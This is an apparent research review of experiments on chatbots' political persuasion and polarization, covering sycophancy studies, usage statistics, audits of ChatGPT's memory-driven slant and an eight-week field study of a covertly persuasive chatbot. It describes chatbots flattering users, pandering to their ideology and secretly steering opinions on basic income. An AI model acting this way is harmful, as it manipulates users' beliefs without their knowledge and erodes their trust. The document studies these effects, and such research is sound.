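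*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before real elections. In the United States, about 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Trump supporters who got the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her, and Harris supporters who got the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than 2 points towards him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about 10 points. The American shifts may have been smaller because most voters had made up their minds about Trump years earlier.

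Much of the persuasive effect fades over time. About a third of the effect that Lin and colleagues found remained after more than a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found 36–42% remaining after one month. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), where chatbots were more persuasive than even champion debaters. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

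These are large effects on opinion, but they don't show that chatbots polarize people. In the 2025 study, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed with the chatbot's position 15.2 points. People who already agreed must have moved less than average, partly because they had less room to move. A chatbot that argued the same side to everybody would therefore bring supporters and opponents of the policy closer together.

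### Chatbots that challenge and chatbots that agree

Other experiments measure polarization directly. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) asked 811 Americans in December 2024 how much the US should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale. Walter treated the middle answer, keeping support at its current level, as unpolarized and excluded people who chose it. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to persuade participants to move towards the middle. Afterwards, polarization on the issue was about 20 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, and the difference was still statistically significant a month later. Most measures of affective polarization hardly changed.

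The comparison group also discussed Ukraine, with a supposedly neutral chatbot. But Walter had instructed it to make people feel validated and more confident in their views, which is close to telling it to be sycophantic. The 20-point difference is between a moderating chatbot and a validating one, so some of it may come from the validating chatbot making people more extreme.

Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, was about immigration. Polarization fell by about 10 percentage points whether people talked to the chatbot, talked to a human who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, or read the arguments. The experiment had no untreated group, and the fall is measured against participants' own earlier answers. Some of it would probably have appeared without any persuasion, because Walter again excluded people who began in the middle, and if someone ticks the most extreme answer on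 a whim, any later change can only be toward a milder one. The comparison among the three formats is still sound, and the chatbot reduced polarization no more than the text did.

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by giving their comparison group a pleasant chat about something non-political. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults, a chatbot argued against one of the other participants' most polarized views, and they ended up with less extreme views than the comparison group. They felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them when the chatbot also acknowledged their points and asked questions than when it argued more bluntly.

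Kim and colleagues had chatbots pose as Democrats or Republicans. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. The thermometer gap was at least 3 points smaller after each of the other three kinds of conversation, including the most predictable one, with a chatbot from the other party that disagreed (although that result disappeared in some checks). The three conversations could have narrowed the gap, or the agreeable one could have widened it. Kim and colleagues chose this baseline because people mostly discuss politics with like-minded members of their own party. That is a sensible reason, but a group with no political conversation would have helped to separate the two explanations.

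*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, examines the effects of chatbot agreement. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. A fourth group talked to it about dogs and cats. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the second experiment, which had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and extended the topics to abortion, immigration and healthcare. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28.

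A third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of flattery from those of facts. Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on how extreme people's opinions were only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but didn't harden opinions by itself. A chatbot could therefore polarize its users without flattering them, by choosing which facts to mention.

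| Experiment | People | Chatbot's instructions | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walter, Ukraine | 811 | Argue for the middle position | Chatbot that validates | Polarization about 20 percentage points lower |
| Walter, immigration | 838 | Argue for the middle position | Participants' earlier answers | Polarization about 10 percentage points lower |
| Hruschka and Appel | 1,035 | Argue against the user | Non-political chat | Less extreme views |
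| Kim and colleagues | 1,983 | Defy expectations about a party | Own-party chatbot that agrees | Thermometer gap 3.12 to 5.29 points smaller |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 in all | Validate the user | Chat about pets | Extremity up 2.68 points |
| | | Question the user | Chat about pets | Extremity down 2.28 points |
| | | None | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |

### The instructions decide the direction

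The two groups of results are compatible. Researchers who told a chatbot to moderate people's views found that it did, and those who told it to agree with people found that their views became more extreme. Lin and colleagues found both effects in one election. People's preferences weakened when the chatbot argued for the other candidate and strengthened when it argued for their own.

Neither result alone can tell us what chatbots do to a society, because that depends on how common each type of conversation is. Suppose every user has one conversation, with either the agreeable or the disagreeable chatbot from Rathje's experiments:

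average change in extremity = (share who get agreement × 2.68) − (share who get disagreement × 2.28)

If half of users get agreement from a chatbot and half get disagreement, average extremity rises by 0.2 points. It rises by 1.7 if 80% get agreement, falls by 1.3 if 80% get disagreement, and doesn't change if 46% get agreement. The experiments estimate the effects of agreement and disagreement, but the share of users who get each depends on what companies build and what people choose.

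A chatbot's instructions don't perfectly predict how it will affect people's views. In *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on experiments with 5,000 participants, a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments supporting their views. People with extreme positions on gun regulation became more moderate than those who did reflective writing or had an AI correct their grammar, even though the exercise might seem likely to entrench their views. The effects had partly faded after a month.

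In the group most relevant to real products, Rathje and colleagues gave the chatbot no special instructions. They had expected this chatbot to make people more extreme, but found no statistically significant increase. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary chatbots harden political opinions through flattery. But the first experiment had only about 270 people per group, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Real products also come with the company's own hidden instructions and often retain information about their users, so their effects may differ.

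Chatbots may also be more sycophantic about some subjects than others. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and that after a single conversation people were less willing to repair a personal conflict. A model that sides with users in personal conflicts won't necessarily agree with them about political issues such as gun control.

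### What to compare a conversation with

The measured effect depends on what the comparison group does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared people who talked politics with a chatbot for up to 500 seconds with people who watched an unrelated video or browsed a blank page. The difference between the groups includes the effects of the chatbot's arguments, of talking to an AI and of thinking about the issue for several minutes. Having the comparison group chat with the AI about pets removes the effect of talking to an AI. A neutral conversation on the same issue would also remove the effect of thinking about it, but Walter's experiment shows how easily a neutral chatbot can itself influence participants.

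None of these comparisons shows whether the chatbot is worse than what people would otherwise have used. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word text it had written. The text alone must have moved people about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41). So the same conversation has an effect of about 10 points compared with no persuasion, but only about 3 compared with reading the text.

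Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, compared arguing about politics with a chatbot to writing an essay alone. Across all 527 participants, the chatbot had no overall advantage in reducing affective polarization. But it shifted opinions more than the essay did when people defended their own views and the chatbot supplied the opposing arguments. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison is imprecise.

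Search engines are probably the most realistic alternative to chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had people research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount, even when the chatbot had instructions to be more persuasive, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found that people learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and more than those with no help. Before California's 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters a chatbot with access to official information and others an ordinary digital voter guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident,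 the opposite of what the sycophantic chatbots did. These studies were mainly about knowledge, but researchers could add feeling thermometers to the same designs.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

People may report the opinion they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Demand effects are a particular problem here because they would produce the same pattern as real persuasion. Someone whose chatbot keeps recommending the middle position may infer that the researcher wants them to choose it, and someone whose chatbot praises their views may feel encouraged to stick to them.

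Rathje's third experiment is evidence that participants weren't only giving the answers they thought the researcher wanted. If they had been, a chatbot that agreed without offering facts should have changed their answers as well as one that agreed and offered facts, because both make the researcher's apparent wishes equally obvious.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as attempts to please the researcher. Their argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained in their 2026 follow-up. The other 11 points could have been real persuasion that wore off, politeness, or both.

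Researchers can also hide the connection between the conversation and the final question. Walter disguised the Ukraine follow-up with a different researcher name, a new page design and unrelated filler questions, and 70% of the original participants took part. Kim and colleagues also presented their follow-up as a separate study. Zhu and colleagues told participants they were helping collect AI training data, and revealed the real purpose only at the end. A disguised follow-up is better than a cover story alone because it also shows whether the effect lasts.

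### Conversations that wouldn't have happened

A single-conversation experiment estimates the effect of a conversation once it happens. Researchers pay people to have the conversation, choose the topic and usually choose the chatbot's position. Researchers call this forced exposure, although participants can often leave early. Hackenburg's participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and most kept going. But they had already signed up to be paid for taking part, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the political conversations in their later experiments, which typically lasted 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

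To estimate the effect in everyday use from such an experiment, researchers need to know how many people would have a similar conversation unprompted. If a conversation moves people 10 points but only 5% of users ever have one like it, the average user moves half a point. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a shift of 0.36 SD after one assigned conversation but 0.034 SD after eight weeks with a chatbot that argued its case only when the topic came up naturally.

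People who would choose to have a conversation may also react to it differently from people assigned to it. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones, and saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The disagreeable chatbot's moderating effect is therefore an average that includes many people who would have avoided it. Those who would choose it may already be open-minded, so it may moderate them less.

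An experiment with one conversation also can't show the effect of repeated use. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot once a month, each conversation moves them 1 point, and each effect shrinks by two-thirds every month. The total would climb towards 1.5 points (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …). It would be lower if people tired of the arguments, and higher if they came to trust the chatbot more.

Finally, these experiments don't expose participants to opposing arguments. Outside the survey, a person who hears a chatbot's case for higher immigration may hear the opposite case from a relative, a newspaper or a different chatbot. A follow-up a month later captures some of this, since people return to their normal sources in the meantime, but it can't separate the influence of rival arguments from forgetting.

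### A better version

A more informative experiment would use the products as companies sell them. Participants would say which of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok they prefer. Researchers would give a random half their preferred chatbot and the other half a random one, adding no instructions of their own. Comparing the two halves would show whether choice matters, and whether people who prefer a particular chatbot respond to it differently from everyone else. Among participants who already have an account with their assigned chatbot, a random subset could use a new account while the rest use their own, with its memory and settings intact.

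Two other groups would research the same issue without a chatbot. One would use a search engine with its AI summaries hidden, and the other would read a short, balanced guide. A third group would do something unrelated to politics. If the chatbot and search groups both became more polarized than this last group, the likely cause would be reading about politics rather than using the chatbot.

Participants should ask questions in their own words, since a scripted question could remove the cues that prompt a chatbot to agree. Researchers would need to save the conversations and measure how often the chatbot took the user's side, because they can't know this in advance with an unmodified product. They should measure the same outcomes as in a deactivation study, including thermometer ratings of each party, and add a question about certainty. They should take these measurements right after the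 conversation and again at least a month later, in a survey that appears unrelated.

Unmodified products will probably have smaller effects than chatbots designed to change users' attitudes. Kim and colleagues had about 490 people per group, and their margins of error imply an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.5 points in the thermometer gap. Detecting a 1-point change with the same precision per person would take about 3,000 people per group. That is a large sample for a survey experiment, but Hackenburg and colleagues have already collected far more responses.

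## Measuring how much politics reaches chatbot users

An experiment with a single conversation can show that a chatbot shifts opinions by, say, 0.30 SD. What that means for a country depends on how many people have such conversations and how long the shift lasts. A rough formula combines the three:

average effect = share of people exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts

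Exposure here means how often, and in what form, political content reaches a user in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of adults discuss politics with a chatbot, that doing so moves them 0.30 SD, and that half of the change lasts:

0.10 × 0.30 SD × 0.5 = 0.015 SD

That effect is about half the size of the Facebook estimate from 2020. With measurements as precise as those in the loneliness experiment, researchers would need about 45,000 adults for an 80% chance of detecting it. If they recruited only people who discuss politics with chatbots, the effect to detect would be 0.15 SD, and about 450 people would be enough. Finding out who is exposed before designing the experiment can therefore greatly reduce the sample needed.

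### When the multiplication fails

The effect used in the formula should be the effect on people who would have the conversation anyway, which paid experiments don't usually measure. If the 10% who discuss politics with chatbots are committed partisans who move only 0.10 SD, the average effect falls from 0.015 to 0.005 SD. The effect could also be larger than the experiments suggest. A reader commenting on *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of usage data, points out that voters presumably ask about things they are unsure of, where new information has more influence.

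Each repeated conversation may have less effect than the last. Suppose a person's first conversation moves them 0.30 SD and each later one has half the effect of the one before. Ten conversations then move them about 0.60 SD, not 3.0 SD. If 10% of people have one conversation each, the average shift across the population is 0.03 SD before any fading. If 1% of people have ten each, it is 0.006 SD, although the total number of conversations is the same.

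How much of a chatbot's effect lasts long enough to matter depends on the outcome being studied. If someone consults a chatbot on the morning of an election and votes that afternoon, almost all of the effect is still present when they vote. For a study of hostility between parties a year later, only the effect that remains after a year matters.

Unequal exposure can also change the gap between two groups when the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who discusses politics with it 0.30 SD to the right, and half of that shift lasts. If 20% of the left and 5% of the right discuss politics with it, the left moves 0.03 SD to the right on average and the right moves 0.0075 SD, so the gap shrinks by 0.0225 SD. With equal exposure, the gap wouldn't change. Researchers therefore have to measure exposure separately for each side.

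### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The most detailed public figures come from *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They are based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, or at most 25 in the whole sample.

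The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses another Anthropic dataset, which sorts conversations by their main subject. Politics and public records made up about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May 2026, roughly the same as home furnishing. The 5.75% is much higher because it also includes conversations that only touch on these subjects, such as academic research on public policy or help with government services. The broad definition may be better for studying polarization, because an answer about why rents are rising can favour one party's explanation even if the user never mentioned a party.

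Political use also rises sharply when people are about to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share was about ten times that of the earlier week. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found a smaller effect for primaries. It compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Conversations about geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise, which makes a coincidence less likely. An experiment that runs in a quiet month will therefore involve much less political use than one that runs up to an election.

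Most of these users want information. In the April and May data, nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Around the midterms, people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. A chatbot could change the result of such a contest without making anyone dislike the other party more.

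All of this concerns Claude. A Pew survey reported by The Next Web found that only 6% of US adults have used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Claude's users may be more or less political than other people. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers ChatGPT messages up to September 2026, but it has less detail about politics.

#### Conversations are not people

The exposure formula requires the share of people exposed, but companies mostly publish shares of conversations or messages. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 25 of the 5,000 conversations (0.5%) are about an election. The share of people exposed could be anywhere from 1%, if one person had all 25 conversations, to 25%, if 25 people had one each.

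The political share of conversations can also change for reasons unrelated to politics. If people start asking a chatbot for twice as much help with their work, the political share falls, even if they read as much about politics as before. Data from a single week also leave out people who asked about politics only in other weeks.

Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots for politics, but they rely on memory and are sensitive to wording. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for this information. About half of adults use chatbots, so this is roughly one user in six. The survey ended more than two weeks before the election, so it probably missed many people who asked closer to election day.

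Broader questions produce higher numbers. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people, found that 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. That is compatible with Pew's 8%, because someone can ask about tariffs without asking about the midterms. The 40% that CITP cites from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center is harder to reconcile with Pew's result, because both figures are for election-related information. Some respondents may have counted AI summaries in search results.

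Many people come across AI search summaries without looking for them. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025. Most searches aren't about politics, so fewer people see political summaries, but nobody knows how many fewer.

| Source | What it counts | When | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
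| *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* | US Claude conversations mainly about politics or public records | April–May 2026 | About 0.5% |
| Anthropic | US Claude conversations about elections or voting | One week before the midterms | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | US Claude conversations touching on politics, policy or social issues | One week before the midterms | 5.75% |
| Anthropic | US Claude conversations about elections or voting | Election Day 2026 | Over 5% |
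| Van Green | US adults using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | October 2026 | 8% |
| Verasight | US adults who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | April 2026 | Up to 44% |
| Eddy | US adults who see AI search summaries at least sometimes, on any subject | 2026 | 77% |

If the hypothetical effect is 0.30 SD and half of it lasts, the average effect is 0.012 SD at 8% exposure and 0.06 SD at 40% exposure. The estimate therefore differs fivefold depending on which survey is used.

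Exposure also varies with age. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. A national average could therefore hide a large effect among younger voters.

The best measure would combine survey answers with chat logs. Researchers could ask a representative panel to share several months of chat history, then count how many people had at least one political conversation and how many had dozens. Getting access to these logs is legally and practically difficult, but even a few hundred histories would show how badly people misremember their use, and researchers could use that to correct larger surveys.

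### What chatbots answer

Usage data show how often people bring up politics but not whether the answers favour a side. Researchers use audits with planned questions to check the answers for bias.

An early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024), tested five chatbots on 333 opinions adapted from tweets. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. This doesn't prove they were adapting to the user, because a chatbot with fixed views also agrees with everyone who shares them. Of the 333 opinions, 199 were in favour of something (feminism or legal abortion, for example) and 134 were against. A chatbot that always took the side in favour would agree about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, without adapting to the user at all. A cleaner test is to send opposite opinions on the same question and see whether the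 chatbot agrees with both.

Audits have become much larger since then. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes one that collected 151,872 answers to common voter questions from seven AI products, including Google's search summaries. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and between English and Spanish. If left-leaning and right-leaning people used different products, they could get different information even if no product adapted its answers to the user.

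#### Programming interfaces and real accounts

Most audits send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query a model directly. This is cheap and lets researchers choose the model and repeat each question as often as they like. But CITP points out that the products people use differ substantially from what the API provides. ChatGPT's consumer version comes with OpenAI's instructions, tools for finding information, and a memory of earlier conversations. An audit through the API would miss any slant that comes from these.

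CITP therefore sent its questions through people's own accounts. In the four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT about the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being shown the memory setting.

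Asking twice is necessary because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. If, for example, two answers without memory differed by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 could be due to memory. CITP found an extra difference of 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

That figure measures how much memory changes the slant in any direction. The shift of 0.10 SD towards the user's own side matters more for polarization. If this shift is the same for both parties, turning memory on adds 0.20 SD, or about 0.17 points on the judges' scale, to the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans receive.

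A user would be unlikely to notice the slant in ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice. It recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. For example, an answer about tariffs can begin with higher prices or with factory jobs and be accurate either way.

The audit may understate personalization. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may already have been personalized. The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, so the questions lacked the hints about a person's politics found in ordinary phrasing. However, the evidence for the 0.10 SD shift is modest, with the p-value reported only as below 0.05. An earlier CITP account reported that memory changed the structure of answers, including how they cited government websites, while the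 November 18 post reports no substantial differences in sources.

#### Users who reveal their politics as they talk

*AI Pandering* examined what happens when users hint at their ideology. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played five characters ranging from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each character could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic, and the researchers ran each combination 100 times. The characters talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology.

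*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots nevertheless drifted towards the character's opinion in most conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This adaptation was strongest for the most extreme characters, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

These results look much more alarming than CITP's, but the characters were unusual users. The *AI Pandering* supplement shows that they were told to debate the chatbot, try to convert it, and end the conversation with a code word once it agreed or seemed impossible to persuade. One measure of agreement used that code word, so it depended on a language model's judgement of whether it had won the argument. Most people who ask Claude about politics appear to want an explanation rather than to change its mind.

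The two audits are compatible. A neutral question gives a chatbot few cues beyond what is in its memory, while an opinionated user supplies new ones in every message. To find out which is closer to everyday use, researchers could take conversations that users had agreed to share, change only the phrases that reveal the user's politics, and compare the same chatbot's answers to both versions. Weighting the results by how often each kind of conversation occurs would give the average slant that users receive.

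### Simulating the effect on opinions

Unlike an audit, Burn-Murdoch's simulation also estimates how the answers affect opinions. But it assumes the size of that effect, moving each simulated user a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's answer.

Turning such a result into a forecast for a country requires a value for every term of the exposure formula. The earlier example, in which the gap shrank from 2.0 to 1.6, assumed that everyone consults the chatbot and that the whole effect lasts. If only 8% consult it and half of the effect lasts, the gap shrinks to 1.984.

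The rule also gives implausible results for users who return. If it applied again with every conversation, ten conversations would shrink the gap from 2.0 to about 0.2, nearly eliminating political disagreement among regular users. Velez and colleagues found a far smaller shift after eight weeks.

The result also depends on how the simulated users talk. If they reveal their opinions and the chatbot's answer moves halfway towards each user's opinion, users at −1 and +1 get answers at −0.5 and +0.5. One conversation then shrinks the gap to 1.8 instead of 1.6, which halves the moderating effect. The simulation is still useful for comparing chatbots if the simulated users ask the sort of questions real people ask.

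### From slanted answers to changed minds

An audit cannot show whether users change their minds, because they may skim the answer, distrust it or already know the facts. Researchers also cannot use CITP's figure of 0.10 SD as the effect on exposed users in the exposure formula, because it is measured in standard deviations of the answers' slant, not of people's opinions.

We still need to know how far a reader's views move for each unit of slant. If, for illustration, an answer that is 1 SD more slanted moves its reader's views by 0.20 SD, the 0.10 SD slant from memory would move them by 0.02 SD. If 10% of people are exposed and half of the effect lasts, the average person's views would move by 0.001 SD. That would be negligible unless the same slant recurs in hundreds of answers and its effects accumulate.

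Researchers could measure the missing number by adding an experiment to the field audit. Participants would give their opinions, write a political question of their own, and read the answer their own chatbot account gives, with memory on for a random half of them and off for the rest. They would answer the opinion questions again immediately afterward and a month later. But detecting a shift of 0.02 SD would take about 25,000 people, given the precision assumed earlier.

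Researchers could more cheaply give people answers that vary much more in slant than a chatbot's memory makes them vary, and estimate how strongly opinions respond. A few thousand participants might be enough. But researchers would have to assume that the effect on opinions is proportional to the slant, which may not be true, because readers might reject an obviously partisan answer but accept a subtle one.

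## Experiments that change a chatbot over weeks of ordinary use

Researchers can also let people use a chatbot for weeks while changing how it behaves, much as they altered feeds on Facebook and X. The results then reflect how rarely politics comes up in ordinary use, as well as the effects of returning to the same chatbot day after day. In November 2026, Velez and colleagues published an experiment of this kind, in which eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against users' political views barely changed their opinions. But no published study has yet measured what happens to people's politics when a chatbot agrees with them for months.

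### A chatbot that argued with its users

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform so they could control its instructions. It had the usual features of a commercial product, including web search, voice conversations and a phone app, and it ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences written by that chatbot.

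Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their earlier opinion on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone
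- 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to bring up basic income briefly, and only when a conversation already touched on a related subject. Velez and colleagues chose this issue because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money, and because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Both features should make persuasion easier. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and could talk about whatever they liked.

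In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, talked to a separate chatbot and answered the questions again. This chatbot argued against the views of the 632 people in the third group and talked to everyone else about autumn. About 81% of each group took the survey, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

### Few openings and a small effect

After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot had come across basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. All three groups got these additions, so the comparison remained fair, but the additions nudged people towards the subject. By the end, 60% of the people with the persuasive chatbot had come across basic income at least once. The chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations.

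Eight weeks of the hidden instruction moved opinions 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden instruction grew over time.

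A pilot on the same platform suggests that a chatbot's covert slant can shift opinions if people discuss the subject at length. During the settling-in period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. It emphasized social media's benefits for mental health to a random half of them and gave the rest a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 SD while the chatbot was under these instructions and by 0.10 SD three weeks later. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant.

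### The effect on people who heard the argument

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never heard the chatbot's argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in the share of people reached. Among those who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points:

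complier average causal effect = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published figure is 0.068 SD, because the inputs above are rounded, and its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.136.

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side (the exclusion restriction). That may not quite hold, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income but hedged, which is one reason more people encountered the topic than heard the argument. If the hedged mentions also moved people towards the assigned side, the estimate of 0.068 SD is too high. Dividing instead by the 60% who encountered the topic gives about 0.057 SD.

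The calculation also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the hidden instruction never stopped anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This is easy to accept here because, without the instruction, the chatbot argued the relevant side to fewer than 1% of people.

If both assumptions hold, 0.068 SD is an estimate of the effect of a few brief mentions of the argument, rather than of one conversation. People count as reached whether they heard the argument once or ten times, and those reached had about 2.7 such conversations on average.

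It is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rarity of the argument therefore explains only part of the tenfold difference. Timing may explain some of the rest, because people in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while those with the persuasive chatbot might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD. A rough breakdown is:

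- counting only people who heard the argument doubles the effect, from 0.034 to 0.068 SD
- looking at people with a recent opening doubles it again, to 0.14 SD
- the remaining difference, from 0.14 to 0.36 SD, is a factor of about 2.6

The length of the argument could explain much of that last factor. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in an ordinary conversation and 212 in the open one. This breakdown is only suggestive, because whether people had a recent opening depended on what they chose to talk about.

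#### Did hearing it more often help?

Some people talk about money and work far more than others. Velez and colleagues predicted how often the chatbot would raise basic income with each participant by running that person's conversations from before the experiment through the chatbot with the hidden instruction. The third of participants with the highest predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

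The test was too imprecise to show whether repetition matters. The treated group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if each had the same effect, that effect would be about 0.028 SD (0.034 ÷ 1.2). The top third should then have moved only 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, which is roughly 0.014 SD for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The study's estimate was −0.003, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038, which includes both 0.014 and zero. People with many openings may also have already thought more about economic policy, which could make them harder to persuade.

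#### Users noticed

The persuasive chatbot was subtle, but its users rated it slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that covertly tried to persuade its users would risk losing them.

This evidence is weaker than the result on opinions, because the differences were barely statistically significant. Trust in the platform didn't fall, and people sent about as many messages as the comparison group. But the study paid them to have ten conversations a week, so it couldn't show whether they would have stopped using a real product.

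### Success would have narrowed disagreement

The chatbot argued against basic income to people who supported it, and for it to people who opposed it. Supporters moved 0.022 SD towards opposition and opponents moved 0.057 SD towards support, so the distance between them shrank by about 0.08 SD. A more persuasive chatbot would have brought them closer together. The experiment therefore tested whether a company could covertly change minds, and its small effect isn't evidence that chatbots don't polarize people.

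The study also wasn't designed to measure polarization between parties. Basic income has had supporters in both parties, so bringing its supporters and opponents closer doesn't necessarily bring Democrats and Republicans closer. The main outcomes didn't include feelings about the parties. Party comparisons would have been difficult anyway, because 52% of participants were registered Democrats and only 16% were registered Republicans.

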